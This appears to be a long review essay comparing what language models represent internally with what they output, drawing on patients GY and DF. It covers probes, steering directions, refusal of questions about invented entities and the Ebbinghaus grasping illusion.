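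The probe still has a small advantage over the 4-billion-parameter model. It correctly judged about 52 of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, so it must also have misjudged about 30 that the model got right, and replacing the model's answers with the probe's would introduce those errors.

### A stuck criterion in a patient and a model

The small model looks like an extreme, reversed version of Phillips's account of GY, in which GY needed a lot of evidence before he would say yes. The model says yes to everything, but both have some ability to tell the cases apart that their yes-or-no answers alone don't reveal. The margin's AUC corresponds to GY's score when choosing between two intervals. Azzopardi and Cowey had to estimate GY's criterion from his answers, whereas researchers can read the model's bias directly from its margins.

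Just as a fixed criterion could not explain GY's results for stationary targets, no threshold can recover the probe's advantage over the margin. But that advantage is at most 0.076, a small part of the gap in the logic test.

Poor ranking can be a major part of the problem in other cases. *Represented but misread* points out that a bias shifts every case alike, so it cannot push a ranking below chance. The study asked models about statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model (a model not yet trained to follow instructions). Yet the answer scores had a d′ of only 0.80 in the base version of OLMo 2 and −0.88 in that of Apertus, the latter equivalent to an AUC of about 0.27, where chance is 0.5. Both models also answered "False" almost every time, so their thresholds were biased too, but correcting the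 thresholds would not have improved the rankings. Training on example dialogues raised d′ to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the highest measurable value in Apertus.

In both base models, a probe trained on ordinary statements about cities ranked false negated statements above true ones. The models' answers may have followed a signal for whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". If so, the models had the relevant information, but their answers drew on the wrong part of it.

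Making a model larger does not always close the gap either. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 96.9% of the time, but the models answered only 35% to 52.5% of the questions correctly. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a biased threshold causes these gaps. Yes was the correct answer to 47.5% of the questions, so a model that always said Yes would score 47.5%, the same score as one of the eight models. A score of 35% is too low for a model that always gives the same answer, and suggests that some models leaned toward common sense when the premises contradicted it.

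### Do models know more than they show?

Much of the evidence for hidden knowledge comes from models that write their answers freely. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using activations at the words that state the answer. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on trivia questions, the probe reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output scores. They also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to select one of the answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong.

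When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, a much simpler predictor did as well as probes of the models' activations. It used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. When keyword matching determined correctness, these features reached an AUC of 0.870 on new material and the probes reached 0.856. When two strong language models labeled the answers more carefully, the features beat probes of the 4-billion-parameter model by 12 to 13 points. The models often failed by writing fragments, so an observer could spot a bad answer by looking at it.

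This does not refute Orgad and colleagues, whose larger models were answering different questions and may have made less obvious mistakes. But it does mean that a probe should have to predict correctness better than the visible text does before anyone credits it with finding hidden knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a result. Activations predicted eventual correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies, but across questions they did not outperform every method that used the visible text. Orgad and colleagues also found a related limit, in that a probe moved from one task to another rarely did better than the output scores.

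*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence of hidden knowledge because its definition includes the model's output scores. The paper pairs correct with incorrect answers to the same question and measures knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is hidden if some score based on activations does better than every score based on the model's output. A general bias toward saying "true" cancels out because it raises the scores of both answers in a pair.

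They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who manufactured a given vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe outscored the best output measure by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A misplaced threshold cannot explain these results, which suggest that output scores do not recover nearly as much in factual recall as they did in the logic test.

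The comparison is still uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of question, whereas the output measures had no training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain why this could matter in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. If a model's first answer always scores 0, and its second scores −1 when correct and −2 when wrong, the model will always pick the first answer, but a probe trained to read the second score can identify the correct answer every time.

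They trained one decoder on a model's final activations and another on its scores for 25 candidate answers. On 193 errors by a fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, they did not detect any advantage for the decoder trained on activations. But both decoders were weak, with accuracies of 14% and 18%, so the test could easily have missed an advantage.

The right remedy depends on which comparison is correct. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, reduced a similar gap by realigning parts of a model's activations as it ran. If the information is already in the output scores, a developer may need only to set a threshold on them. Villuri and colleagues could establish this for their logic test because every label was exact and every answer was meant to be one word. They tested no model above 8 billion parameters and no task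 with natural, disputable labels, such as medical triage, where researchers have also reported a gap between probes and answers.

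## Patient DF and the two visual streams

In the logic test, Qwen3-0.6B's activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its answers did not. A patient known as DF has the opposite problem, acting correctly on shapes she cannot recognise.

In 1988, when DF was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her in the shower. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that the lack of oxygen left her able to see colours and textures but unable to recognise everyday objects, or even her husband, by sight. She could not tell a square block from an oblong one of the same area. Neurologists call this condition visual form agnosia. Unlike GY, who lost the primary visual cortex (V1) on one side, DF kept most of hers. Her worst damage is further along the visual pathway, in the lateral occipital cortex, an area on each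 side of the brain that helps people recognise objects by their shape.

### Vision for perception and vision for action

Signals leave the primary visual cortex along two main routes. The *ventral stream* leads to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the *dorsal stream* leads to the back of the parietal lobe, near the top of the head. On an older view, the ventral stream identified objects and the dorsal stream located them. In 1992 Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the streams differ in what the brain uses them for. The ventral stream supports perception, by which they mean recognising, remembering and reporting things. The dorsal stream guides movements as they happen. On this account both streams process an object's size and shape, one for identifying the object and the other for picking it up.

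The brain's wiring fits the proposal. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, notes that dorsal areas connect directly to structures that control the eyes and limbs. Ventral areas have few or no such connections and instead connect to regions involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour. Henke (2024), in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, explains why Milner and Goodale think a single stream would do both jobs badly. Reaching for a mug requires its position relative to the hand, which changes throughout the movement, while recognising it requires features that stay the same as the person moves around.

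### Posting cards and grasping blocks

Milner and colleagues first tested DF with an upright disc with a large slot, which they set at different angles. When DF tried to describe or show the angle, her answers had little or no relation to it. But when she reached out from arm's length to put her hand or a card through the slot, she had no difficulty. Video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it left the starting point. Goodale and colleagues repeated the test with a plaque. DF could post it through the slot accurately, but she could not turn it to match the slot's angle while keeping her arm still.

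They also gave her flat blocks that ranged from a strip 10 cm by 2.5 cm to a 5 cm square. The blocks had the same surface area, colour, texture and weight, so DF could not use those features to tell them apart. Healthy people who reach for an object open their finger and thumb wider than the object, with the widest opening about three-quarters of the way there. The wider the object, the wider they open their hand:

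widest grip = a + b × width of object

The slope b, which researchers call grip scaling, is how many millimetres the grip widens for each extra millimetre of object width. DF opened her grip wider for wider blocks when she reached for them, but when she had to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching, her answers were unrelated to the actual width. She used her finger and thumb in both tasks, so an inability to put widths into words cannot explain the difference.

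Damage to the dorsal stream can cause the reverse pattern, called optic ataxia. According to *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* (2024), people with this condition can fluently describe what they see but have severe difficulty acting on it. Goodale and colleagues compared DF with RV, who had optic ataxia after damage to both parietal lobes, using the same irregular, pebble-like shapes. DF could not tell one shape from another, but she placed her finger and thumb where they would hold a shape steady. RV easily told the shapes apart, but placed her fingers so badly that the shapes often slipped from her grasp.

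DF's results alone might mean only that grasping needs less information about shape than recognition does, but RV's results are hard to explain that way. Together the two patients became the standard example of a double dissociation between perception and action.

### What DF's hand could not do

DF's grasp fails when she has to remember the object. Goodale and colleagues showed her a block, took it away, and two seconds later asked her to reach as if it were still there. Her grip no longer varied with the block's width, whereas healthy people's grips still vary with width after a 30-second delay. DF does not have a general memory problem, since she opened her hand wider when pretending to pick up an orange than a strawberry, and with her eyes closed she could show a length of 5 cm as accurately as healthy people. Goodale and Milner concluded that the dorsal stream works only with what is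 in view, and that a delayed grasp relies on a stored perception of the object, which DF never formed.

However, Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015) point out in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* that the delay test changed two things at once. DF could no longer see the block, and she felt only the table at the end of her reach. In another test from the same period, she could see a block throughout but grasped an imaginary copy 7.5 cm to one side of it, so she again felt only the table. The original report counted this as a failure too. When Whitwell and colleagues compared the old data with eight new controls, DF's slope was not reliably lower than theirs. It was still about 1.6 standard deviations below their average, and with so few controls the result does not establish that her performance was normal. But her performance was far better than after the delay,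 when her slope was close to zero.

She also struggles with complex shapes. When DF tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped opening, she succeeded about half the time, and her errors were almost always about 90 degrees. She seems to have lined up one edge without combining it with the other. Her hand took the same default posture for a cross at any orientation. Milner suggests that the dorsal stream alone can follow only one main axis at a time, and that healthy people rely on the ventral stream for anything more complicated.

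### How intact is DF's dorsal stream?

Goodale and Milner treated DF's dorsal stream as mostly undamaged. But her early scans showed some damage on the left where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, and later scans showed it on both sides. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale defend the original account by citing scans made while DF was grasping. These show strong activity in the anterior intraparietal area, the part of the dorsal stream most closely linked to grasping.

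Her actions are not entirely normal either. In 2012 Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new controls. Her grip scaling for blocks was within their range, but she posted cards slightly less accurately and chose somewhat worse places to grip the pebble-like shapes. Whitwell and colleagues later pooled several studies of the blocks and found a modest but reliable deficit with those too.

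These deficits rule out a *classic* dissociation, in which the patient performs one task normally and fails the other. DF meets the criteria for a *strong* dissociation, which allows a deficit in both tasks but requires a much larger one in one of them. The gap between her two scores must also be larger than normal variation among healthy people would explain. DF's slope was only somewhat shallower than the controls' when she grasped the blocks, but nearly zero when she estimated their widths.

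Her pointing raises a more serious problem. In *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014) had DF and nine controls point at red dots in 12 positions on a screen. When DF could look at the dots, she was as accurate as the controls in all but one condition. When she had to keep looking at the centre, she missed the middle and far dots by much more than the controls did, with either hand and on both sides. People with optic ataxia from damage to both parietal lobes make the same errors.

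Whitwell and colleagues accept that DF's dorsal damage probably causes these errors, but they attribute reaching to the side and grasping to different parts of the dorsal stream. They cite MH, a man with optic ataxia whose grip is abnormal when he reaches for things to one side but normal when the same things are close enough to pick up without reaching. Hesse and colleagues reply that DF's errors are as large as those of most well-documented patients with optic ataxia, so it is hard to attribute her other successes to an intact dorsal stream. They suggest that she points accurately at what she looks at because she can use the direction of her gaze to locate it.

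Gaze direction could explain DF's accurate pointing but not her grip, because it does not reveal how wide a block is. People with optic ataxia also point fairly well at things they look at directly, so DF's pointing does not distinguish her from them. The evidence for a double dissociation therefore has to come from how patients such as DF and RV use an object's shape.

### Grasping without touch

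Thomas Schenk proposed that DF's grip depends on touch. In 2012 he had her reach for an object she saw in a mirror. Nothing was behind the mirror, so her hand closed on air, and her grip stopped varying with the object's width. Schenk concluded that DF normally uses what she feels at the end of each grasp to correct the next one, and that her poor vision is not enough on its own. If so, she might fail to estimate widths because she gets no such feedback when estimating, and a separate visual system for action would not be needed to explain why she can still grasp.

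Whitwell, Milner and Goodale answered that reaching for something one cannot touch is a pantomime in which people pretend to grasp what they consciously see, and that DF cannot do this because she does not see the shape. To test the two explanations, they always placed an object of the same width behind the mirror while varying the width of the object shown in the mirror. Touch now gave DF no information about the visible width, yet her grip still changed with it. In another test, DF picked up each block immediately after estimating its width, and her estimates did not improve.

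These results are strong evidence against Schenk's claim that touch teaches DF how wide to open her hand. The evidence for the pantomime explanation comes mostly from healthy people. When Whitwell and colleagues removed the object behind the mirror in their 2015 experiments, healthy volunteers reached more slowly, opened their hands less and had steeper slopes. They did the same when openly asked to pantomime. It is less clear why touch should matter to a visual system for action. The hand reaches its widest opening before it touches anything, so the lack of touch on earlier attempts must somehow change how a person makes the next one.

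Schenk had made a different objection in 2006, which these experiments do not answer. According to *Sharing the World* (2025), he found that DF could judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger but not which was nearer to a cross. The same difference appeared when she had to move instead of judge. On this account, DF has lost information about where objects are relative to one another but kept information about where they are relative to her hand. This might also explain the blocks, because she could grasp a block using the position of each edge relative to her hand, but judging its width requires the distance between the edges. Schenk's account still separates two kinds of visual processing, but by the kind of spatial information they use rather than by whether the person is perceiving or acting.

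### Does an illusion fool the hand?

Goodale and Milner's theory also makes a prediction about healthy people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger when surrounded by small circles and smaller when surrounded by large ones. If the ventral stream produces the illusion and the dorsal stream controls grasping, the hand should open to fit the disc's real size. In 1995 Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale reported that the illusion affected people's judgments of the disc's size but had little effect on their grip.

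Later studies disagreed about whether the illusion affected the grip, although the size of the effect varied little. *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016) lists six experiments, including the one from 1995, in which the illusion changed the grip by 0.95 to 1.6 mm. Goodale and others suggested that this change came from the gap between the disc and the surrounding circles, not from how large the disc looked. In the usual display, the small circles are close to the disc and the large ones are farther away. People might fit their fingers into the gap when it is wide, but open their hands enough to clear the whole display when it is narrow.

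Kopiske and colleagues tested this explanation with 144 people, 36 in each of four laboratories, and had their methods reviewed and accepted before collecting any data. They separately varied the size of the surrounding circles and their distance from the disc. The table shows the average widest grip in millimetres.

| Surrounding circles | Close to the disc | Far from the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.12 | 68.53 |
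| Large | 68.03 | 67.97 |

If people were avoiding obstacles, they should have opened their hands wider for large, close circles than for small, distant ones. Instead, they opened them 0.5 mm less. In the usual comparison, between small, close circles and large, distant ones, the illusion changed the grip by 1.15 mm, about half the standard deviation across participants of the difference in grip between the two displays.

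To compare this with perception, the researchers had to allow for different slopes. When people showed the disc's size with finger and thumb without seeing their hand, they widened the gap by 1.60 mm for each extra millimetre of disc. When they grasped, the figure was 0.92 mm. The same illusory change in size would therefore look much larger in the estimates than in the grip. The correction divides the raw effect by the slope:

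corrected effect on grip = 1.15 / 0.92 = 1.25 mm

This is about 4% of a 30 mm disc. After the correction, the illusion was about as strong in grasping as in three tests of perception. Kopiske and colleagues also gave each person two discs that looked the same size in their different surroundings but actually differed by 1.15 mm on average. The statistical evidence favoured the grip following the apparent sizes over it following the real sizes by more than 400 to 1.

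### One disc or two

Whitwell and Goodale objected that the theory predicts a difference between grasping and perception only when people see two Ebbinghaus displays side by side, as in the 1995 experiment. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues reply in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* that Goodale's own group had earlier used single displays as evidence for the theory. They also report that their critics now accept that a single display affects grasping as much as perception, and that obstacles do not explain why.

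Comparing two discs directly makes the illusion about 50% stronger than judging each one separately. People grasp only one disc at a time, so it is hard to compare perception and grasping fairly. A 1998 experiment by Haffenden and Goodale avoided this problem by asking people to show the size of one disc with their finger and thumb. But its two measures of perception differed, with an illusion of about 4.7 mm in those estimates and only 2.4 mm when people matched the discs by eye.

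Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, returned to paired displays and analyzed data from 19 people. When a pair of discs looked equal, the illusion was about as strong in finger-and-thumb estimates as in spoken judgments. It had no detectable effect on the grip, even after correction for the slopes. They also tracked eye movements, because looking back and forth between the displays might strengthen the illusion. Before moving their hands, people switched between the displays less often when they were about to estimate than when about to grasp, so where they looked does not explain the result.

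The two findings are hard to reconcile. If a single display changes the grip by more than a millimetre, adding a second display should not make the effect disappear. An experiment with 19 people would miss an effect as large as the one the four laboratories found about half the time. But Whitwell and colleagues found a reliable difference between estimates and grips, which a missed effect would not fully explain. The theory's supporters still need to explain why the hand would resist the illusion only when a second display is present.

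### Two representations or two systems

Henke argues that both sides have expected the illusion experiments to settle too much. Milner and Goodale make two claims: that perception and action use different visual representations, and that separate systems produce them. The second claim is stronger, because a single system could produce two representations. To support the first claim, researchers need only one repeatable case in which the same illusion affects judgment and movement differently under the same conditions. Even a small difference would be enough, and the illusion could still affect the movement.

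One of Henke's examples uses a hollow mask lit so that it looks like an ordinary face. Króliczak and colleagues asked people to judge the position of a small magnet on the mask, and the answers followed the illusion. When the same people quickly flicked the magnet off, they reached to its real distance, even though goggles blocked their view as soon as they moved.

The philosopher Thor Grünbaum points out that different behaviour does not prove different representations. Judgment and movement could use the same representation in different ways. For example, the hand might use the positions of a disc's edges rather than its overall size. Henke replies that Grünbaum would need a different process to correct each illusion in each kind of movement, a much more complicated explanation than two representations. This reply makes Grünbaum's explanation less likely but does not rule it out, and it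 depends on those other illusions continuing to produce differences between judgment and movement. Henke concludes that the illusion evidence strongly supports two representations but only moderately supports two systems.

### How the streams work together

Interfering directly with the brain gives better evidence about separate systems than illusions do. Milner describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the anterior intraparietal area of healthy people disrupted both immediate and delayed grasps, while pulses to the lateral occipital cortex disrupted only delayed ones. This is what we would expect from DF's results, and it shows that the two areas contribute differently to grasping. It also means that the ventral stream helps guide the hand when the object is out of sight. Anatomical studies of monkeys have found connections in both directions between the streams.

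A newer case suggests that this cooperation also matters when the object is in view. Lederer, Fimm and colleagues (2025), in *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams*, tested AC, who developed agnosia after a cardiac arrest at 29. He named all 26 everyday objects shown in their natural colours, but only 4 of 26 painted black. He also grasped objects less well than 11 healthy men did, and the gap was larger when the objects were black. Lederer and colleagues suggest that the dorsal stream uses colour too. But AC also used colour to recognise objects, and recognising them may have helped him grasp them. His only MRI scan was taken 18 days after the cardiac arrest, so the state of his dorsal stream is uncertain.

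The evidence therefore supports partly separate processing for different uses of vision, with a good deal of exchange between the streams. In DF, information about a block's width reaches her hand but not her judgment of the width. Someone measuring the gap between her finger and thumb could estimate the width better than she can. Qwen3-0.6B showed the reverse pattern, recognising without acting. Researchers have also claimed a double dissociation in language models between detecting a falsehood and steering the answer.

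## Invented places and people: detecting a falsehood versus steering the answer

That claim comes from Galeone and colleagues, who asked Gemma 2-2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. On 100 such questions, the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet a linear probe trained on 50 invented and 50 real entities told them apart with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward.

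Invented names tend to look unusual, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The length of a name's input vector, before the model has computed anything, separates the two groups with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues answer that one of the model's attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) also separates obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993. They conclude that the model tracks how familiar an entity is. That may be right, but obscure names are often unusual strings of letters too.

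### Two directions made from words

Galeone and colleagues built one detection direction by subtracting the average activations for real entities from those for invented ones. They built a second from the model's output weights, since pushing the activations along a token's row of weights raises that token's score. The first word of a reply often shows whether an answer or a refusal is coming, so they averaged the rows for some opening words and subtracted the average for others:

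| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Intervention (refusal) | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The detection direction in this table separates invented from real entities almost perfectly. But it consists of ways to begin a reply, so it was likely to affect the reply too.

If the detection and refusal directions both have length 1, their cosine is the dot product d_det · d_ref. It measures how far a push of length 1 along one direction moves the activations along the other. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here it was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02 (1/√2304), so 0.12 is well above chance but far from 1. The detection direction made from average activations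 had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

The cosine between the two word-based directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and almost identical in Gemma 2-2B before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). Galeone and colleagues take this stability as a sign that pretraining keeps detection and action apart. However, they used the same words in every model, and three of the words appear in both directions. "I" is added in both and "The" is subtracted in both, while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. If the rows were equally long and otherwise unrelated, each shared word would contribute 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, with a minus sign for "It":

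cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(2/5) × √(1/2)) ≈ 0.11

The choice of words could therefore account for nearly all of the 0.12 in Gemma. One would expect reusing the lists to produce a stable cosine across models, whatever the models had learned about invented countries.

### Why output format looks different

Galeone and colleagues contrast invented entities with a much simpler behaviour. When someone asks Gemma 2-2B for JSON, it always wraps it in a code block, which begins with three backticks. The researchers subtracted the row for the backticks from the row for an opening brace, the character that begins plain JSON. The resulting direction showed which format the model was about to use. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the code block every time, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

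This is the direction u from the logit margin, with a brace and backticks in place of YES and NO. It is used both to detect the choice between two tokens and to change that choice, so detection and control are almost the same by construction. But whether Norlandia exists is a fact about the question, and it affects the reply only if the model uses it.

The contrast in cosines is also misleading. Format has a cosine of 1 only because Galeone and colleagues used the same vector to detect it and to control it. When they built a format detector from average activations instead, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled format, as with invented entities. They therefore reject the idea that the cosine predicts whether a behaviour can be steered. They add that there is no single detection direction to measure, since their two detectors for invented entities were about 83 degrees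 apart.

They propose testing instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour can also detect it. The format direction passes with an AUC near 1, while the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. This test is more informative than measuring an angle, but researchers can run it only after finding a direction that controls the behaviour.

### Pushing along the detector

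Galeone and colleagues pushed along each of the two detectors and got opposite effects. Pushing along the one made from average activations reduced refusals, so the model made up more answers. Pushing along the one made from words, whose cosine with refusal was 0.12, cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 real questions. Amplifying an internal feature that responded to unfamiliar names changed nothing, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two groups. Perfect detection with failed control therefore fairly describes several detectors, but not the one made from words.

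To bridge the gap, they rotated the word-based detection direction toward the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_det + sin θ · d_⊥

where d_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to d_det. They tried six angles on 20 invented entities, always with the same strength of push. Without a push, the model refused 12 of the 20 questions. With the pure detection direction it refused 17, with a 15-degree rotation 18, and with d_⊥ alone 16. In this small test, the detector steered at least as well as the direction meant for steering.

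They then tried the 15-degree rotation on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for 30 subtler inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. However, they didn't test the pure detection direction on these questions. It might have done just as well, since the rotated direction still has a cosine of 0.97 with it. The strength of the push clearly mattered, because refusals of the subtler inventions fell from 60% to 33% when they reduced it by a third.

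### Copying the name

Galeone and colleagues also suggest that the signal that a name is invented does not change the model's answer because a mechanism for copying names overwhelms it. Near the last layer, the most likely next token after the Norlandia question was "Nor", the start of the name, with a probability of about 99%. The part of the activation vector perpendicular to the detection direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it, and removing the part along it left the prediction of "Nor" essentially unchanged.

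But the part of a 2,304-number vector that lies along any single direction is usually small. For a random direction, the perpendicular part would typically be about 48 times as large, so a ratio of 12 does not show that anything has masked the signal. The ratio was even higher for real entities, and the model answered questions about those correctly. The model can also still answer truthfully after copying the name, since "Norlandia is a fictional country" starts with the same token.

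Another part of the explanation is that the detection direction lowers the scores of refusal words and raises the score of "The". This fits the results for the detector made from average activations, which increased fabrication, but is hard to reconcile with those for the word-based detector, which subtracts the row for "The" and reduced fabrication.

### Is it a double dissociation?

Llama 3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity in the comparison, although its two word-based directions were also nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.20). Galeone and colleagues argue that its refusals cannot depend on the detection direction. They conclude that the two models form a double dissociation, in which Gemma detects without acting and Llama acts without using the detector.

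Gemma and Llama do not form a double dissociation by the standard of DF and RV, the patient with optic ataxia. Each of those patients had lost an ability that the other kept, whereas Llama has lost nothing. It answers questions about real entities and refuses those about invented ones, so it must distinguish between them. As Galeone and colleagues acknowledge, that distinction must affect Llama's refusals by some route that their directions do not capture. The reverse of Gemma would be a model with working refusals but damaged detection, and it is hard to see how such a model could refuse the right questions.

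The results for Gemma may still show a single dissociation, where the model has information about which entities are invented but often doesn't act on it. Llama can act on such information, but the two models also differ in training data, size and design, so comparing them can't show whether detection and refusal are separate processes in either one.

### Detectors that do steer Gemma

Other work on the same small Gemma model found a detector that controls refusals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* chosen from thousands, each with its own direction. They looked for features that were active when the model could not recall facts about a basketball player, film, city or song, and inactive when it could.

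Amplifying the best such feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Ferrando and colleagues amplified random features as a control. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation vector, and a change that large can disturb a model in many ways. More convincingly, refusals fell sharply when they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction. The model's refusals must therefore have depended on that direction, or on something closely tied to it.

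They also found part of the mechanism by which this happens. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made some attention heads in later layers attend less to the entity's name, where they normally collect facts about it. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9, while the feature that Galeone and colleagues amplified without effect was in layer 22 of 26. A feature that late can influence only the few remaining layers, which may explain the different results. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

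Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model was about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly. In Gemma 2 2B, steering along the probe's direction by about a third of the activation vector's length turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for steering by the same amount in random directions. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), steering along directions for refusals due to missing knowledge also increased refusals in general, strongly in Llama and less so in Gemma.

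Kazei's results for another model, Qwen3-1.7B, show why the angle between directions is such weak evidence about control. Steering along any of three directions that were 50 to 81 degrees apart made most wrong answers begin like refusals, usually with "As", the start of "As of my knowledge cutoff". The directions most closely tied to those opening words needed the weakest steering, even though they were not the best at detecting an upcoming refusal. Only about a third of the replies became refusals, while the rest continued with an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals about as often.

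### Scoring detection and steering separately

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) went beyond refusal and compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Gemma 2. The detection test was to pick out passages that contained a concept, and the steering test was to make the model work the concept into its replies to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

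| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but the difference between averages steered more than twice as well. ReFT-r1, a single direction that Wu and colleagues trained to do both, did better still. The sparse autoencoder features were much worse than the probe at detection but slightly better at steering. Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any of these methods.

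Part of the reason may be that some features detect a concept in the input while others promote it in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each feature in Gemma 2 on how well it matched the words that activated it and on how strongly it promoted related words in the output. Few features scored highly on both. Early-layer features mostly tracked the input, while late-layer features mostly drove the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering with sparse autoencoders two to three times as effective as AxBench had reported.

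Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also improved on that result. They used labelled online forum posts to work out what each feature represented, then kept features that affected the output. Their steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. The poor AxBench score for sparse autoencoders therefore came partly from choosing features by what activates them, the same mistake as choosing a steering direction because it detects a concept well.

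### Between the best probe and the mean difference

AxBench compared a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous range of them in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

As before, Δμ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ describes the variation within each class. I is the identity matrix, which treats every dimension alike. A small λ corrects for the variation almost fully, which helps detection up to a point, while a very large λ leaves only Δμ. They predicted in advance that the best direction for steering would be closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was.

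This held for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. When they repeated the test at ten depths, it held in 59 of the 60 combinations of concept, model and depth. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. But for truthfulness, pushing along the best probe moved the model toward the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along Δμ, when both had the same side effects on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ.

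They also predicted that some direction between the two would steer at least 10% better than Δμ on new data. The prediction failed for truthfulness in every model. It held for sentiment, with gains of 27% to 56%, but the probe and steering tests had used different texts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, though the best probe and the best steering direction remained separate.

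Angles do have some predictive value within this range of directions. If only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour, then

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_w / a_Δμ) × cos(w, Δμ)

where a_w and a_Δμ are the strengths at which the two pushes have equal side effects. This predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, although some of the predicted effects were too small or too large. The formula requires a direction that is already known to steer, along with measurements of the side effects. A cosine between two lists of words provides neither.

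Sadeghi and Becker's third prediction was that probes would transfer between models better than steering directions. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used these maps to transfer both probes and steering directions. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and the transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions. Probes kept more in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds set in advance. The comparisons also used the same three models, so they are not independent.

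### Making a model abstain

Llama 3.1 8B seems to show the gap between detection and action on questions with no known answer, such as predictions about the future. A probe separated 2,338 answerable questions from 1,031 unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds) of 97.4%. But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so it was no more likely to abstain when a question was unanswerable.

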